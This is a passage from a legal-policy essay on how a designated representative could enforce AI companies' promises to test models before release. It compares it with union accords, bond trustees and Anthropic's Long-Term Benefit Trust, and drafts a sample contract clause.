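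Later agreements kept the binding promises between companies and unions but changed where they applied and who ran the programme. A transition agreement replaced the original in 2018. In 2020 the new RMG Sustainability Council, whose board includes manufacturers as well as brands and unions, took over inspections, training and complaints in Bangladesh. International Accord's *Agreement on new, expanded Accord* (2021) announced a successor agreement, starting September 1, 2021, that covered health and safety in general and provided for expansion to other countries. Signatories agreed on a programme for Pakistan in December 2022, and another international agreement followed in 2023. The 2021 agreement required the steering committee to write a new dispute procedure, but The Fashion Law notes that the 2013 timelines would apply until it did.

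### Local coalitions and developers

American property developers make similar contracts, called community benefits agreements, with local groups. The developer promises jobs, cheaper housing or parks, and in return the groups support the project or at least stop opposing it. Because the groups give something of value, they can sue as parties.

In March 2006, Yale-New Haven Hospital needed local approval for a $430 million cancer centre, so it made a deal with the city, a coalition of residents and a health workers' union. The hospital's promises included letting its workers vote on joining the union without intimidation, and the hospital and the union accepted an arbitrator. That December, the arbitrator found that the hospital had broken the rules for the vote. In 2007, she ordered it to pay about $4.5 million, roughly half to the union and half to the workers who would have voted. The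 union could claim for the money it had spent on a campaign that the hospital spoiled, but a consumer group enforcing the example clause would lack that advantage.

An agreement over the Atlantic Yards development in Brooklyn worked out much worse. The developer, Forest City Ratner, signed it in 2005 with eight groups, some of which took money from the company. The agreement called for an independent monitor to check whether the developer kept its promises on jobs and housing. When the arena opened in 2012, nobody had hired the monitor, and the groups did not sue the developer over it. They had the right to enforce the agreement, which members of the public usually lack, but it did little good because some of them depended on the company they were supposed to watch.

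### What bondholders do

Large companies that borrow from thousands of bondholders already deal with a single representative. US law generally requires a trustee for bonds sold to the public, and the contract usually stops bondholders from suing on their own. Holders of at least 25% of the bonds must first ask the trustee to act, offer to cover its costs and wait, often for 60 days. If the trustee still does nothing, they can sue, unless the majority has told the trustee otherwise. Any bondholder can sue for their own overdue interest or principal without taking these steps.

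This system protects the borrower from many separate lawsuits and makes a general settlement possible. In 2011, Bank of New York Mellon agreed to an $8.5 billion settlement with Bank of America on behalf of investors in 530 trusts. The trusts held mortgages from Countrywide, a lender that Bank of America had bought, and many of the loans were worse than Countrywide had promised. A New York court approved most of the settlement in 2014 over the objections of investors who thought it too small, and an appeals court approved the rest a year later.

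But the trustee had acted only after 22 large investors, including BlackRock and PIMCO, pressed it to. Bond trustees are usually cautious because the borrower chooses and pays them, and until the borrower defaults, they have to do little beyond what the contract lists. Rich investors can overcome this caution, but a threshold of a quarter of the public would mean organizing 85 million Americans, so a safety contract would need a far lower one. Members of the public may also disagree about how long to delay a useful model for a test, whereas bondholders all want their money back.

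### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given a representative the power to choose directors rather than to sue over a promise. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, describes a trust with "financially disinterested trustees". The trust holds a special share, Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board but carries no right to profits and no general vote. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the trustees are supposed to help it balance its goals, which include the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

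Trustees who thought the company was releasing dangerous models could replace most of its directors, which is more than a judge could do under the example clause. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. Their power to elect directors also does not oblige the company to run any particular test, so it gives them no promise to enforce in court.

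Trustees can also be slow to use their power. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that a director resigned in May and the trust had not filled the seat by October 7. The trust then had three directors on a board of six, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The beneficiaries of a trust can ordinarily sue a careless trustee. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim and has no beneficiaries who could sue. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the company could enforce the trust, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. Both have more reason to complain if the trustees neglect profits than if the trustees let the company move too fast, and a member of the public worried about its speed has no right to sue.

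The power to change the trust matters just as much. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge the trust's strength while the details were secret. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later found some reassurance in the company's charter, which also required at least 75% of the board to vote for changes affecting the trust. Anthropic has since amended that charter, and loops found that the newer version required the trust's consent to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock. Any way of dismantling the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

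The October filing added two more groups: the seven co-founders, who would hold a share with 50.1% of the general vote, and employees, who would receive another class of stock that votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded after a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The public's representative can therefore lose its power to the people it is meant to check. They run or work for the company, and most own part of it, though they may well care more about safety than outside investors do.

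Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' control ends once fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but sees it as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. In October, its four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

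On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* who could say no when profit conflicts with the company's mission. The trustees can, through the directors they choose, as long as the founders and employees let them keep that power.

Meta has been more open about a comparable trust, which supports the Oversight Board, a body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. The Oversight Board (2026) publishes the agreement, which creates an irrevocable, non-charitable trust under Delaware law. Publishing the agreement does not make the trust independent of Meta, which founded it. An amendment that the Oversight Board (2023) released has a space for Meta to sign its consent.

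### Designing a representative

A company will usually want to choose the representative, or at least to veto candidates, because it fears handing its secrets to an opponent. Bond issuers choose their trustees for similar reasons. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, which limits the company's influence over who is chosen but could produce a board of like-minded friends. Under the Accord, existing unions with their own members acted as the representatives. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to let several outside organisations, such as a hospital association, a consumer group and a university, each nominate one member. Each would have its own agenda, but the company would find it harder to win over all of them.

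The company will probably have to pay for the representative, since the public has no way to collect a fee from itself. Annual payments would let the company punish a troublesome representative by paying late. It would be safer to put several years' funding into an independent account when the parties sign. The amount need not be large. Two analysts, an office and some legal advice might cost $1 million a year, half the price of the laboratory test in the example.

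Few people would trust a representative the company could dismiss, but one that nobody could dismiss might do nothing for years. The trustees at Anthropic serve one-year terms, so their colleagues can quickly drop a trustee who is lazy, or one who dissents. Longer terms would protect dissenters. The nominating organisations could remove a member early only for a listed reason, such as taking money from the company, and the member could ask a court to review the decision.

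A full test report could help rivals and criminals, so companies have good reasons to limit what a representative sees. But a representative that sees only a summary has to trust the company's account of its own compliance. The representative could instead read the full report under a duty of confidentiality, though that duty should not stop it from announcing that the company has released a model without a test. It would also need notice of releases under the example clause. Anthropic's trust already receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

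Whether the representative may settle is more contentious. A representative that can never settle will waste money on hopeless or trivial cases, and the company will have no reason to negotiate. One that can settle freely might give up a vital test in exchange for a donation to its own funds. A judge reviewed the Countrywide investors' settlement, whereas the garment unions settled privately. It would be reasonable to let the representative settle claims about money or past delays, but not to let it excuse the company from testing a model that people are still using. The representative should also have to publish every settlement and name the company.

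The last problem is that the representative may be captured or stay silent. California's attorney general, the promisee in OpenAI's memorandum, at least has to answer to voters. A private body does not, so others need a way to act when it fails. One option is to adapt the bond trustee's rule and let, say, 500 people demand that the representative act, then sue the company themselves if it doesn't. Activists could easily find 500 signatures, as a company would object, but the 500 could bring only one suit between them and could win only if the company had skipped a test.

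### The example clause with a representative

A new version of the example clause, with the same schedules as the earlier redraft, could make the representative a co-signatory:

1. The company promises the investor and the representative, each of whom may enforce this promise alone, that it will not release a model above the threshold until an approved laboratory has completed the tests.
2. The representative may seek an order to perform without showing any loss of its own. The company accepts that damages would be inadequate.
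3. If the company releases an untested model, it shall also pay $10 million into a fund that helps hospitals and other public services protect themselves. The parties regard this as a fair estimate of what those services would spend.
4. Three named organisations shall each appoint one member of the representative for five years. No member may hold a financial interest in the company or the investor.
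5. On signing, the company shall pay $5 million into an independent account for the representative's first five years. It may not reclaim the money.
6. The company shall give the representative 30 days' notice of any release, the model's score and the laboratory's full report. The representative shall protect business secrets but may publish the fact of a breach.
7. No change to this clause takes effect without the representative's written consent and published reasons. The investor's default does not release the company.
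8. The representative may not excuse a test of a model that remains in use. It shall publish all settlements.
9. If 500 adults living in the United States ask the representative in writing to act on a breach and it has not sued within five working days, they may together bring one suit in its place.

A judge could still refuse an order despite the second term, but Delaware's courts often give weight to such an agreement. The payment in the third term is for a single breach. A daily charge would put more pressure on the company, but after a few weeks it would look much more like a penalty.

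The notice period would have helped most in the story of the secret amendment, where the company released its model on November 20, 2027, seven weeks after the investor agreed to drop the clause. If a representative had been a party, that agreement would not have affected the representative's right to a test. The company would have had to notify the representative of the release by October 21, a month before any member of the public could have been hurt, and a judge could have heard the case while the model was still on the company's servers. If the company had given no notice, it would have broken a second promise, though the representative might have learned of this only on the day of the release.

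The new version gives individuals fewer rights than the redraft that named everyone. The citizen can sue only if 499 other people join him and the representative has done nothing. The patient gains a better chance that somebody will stop the model before it reaches her hospital, but she still has no contract claim for her injuries. The company deals with one informed body that can agree to sensible changes. It may prefer this to dealing with the whole population, but it must also pay the salaries of the people who look for its breaches.
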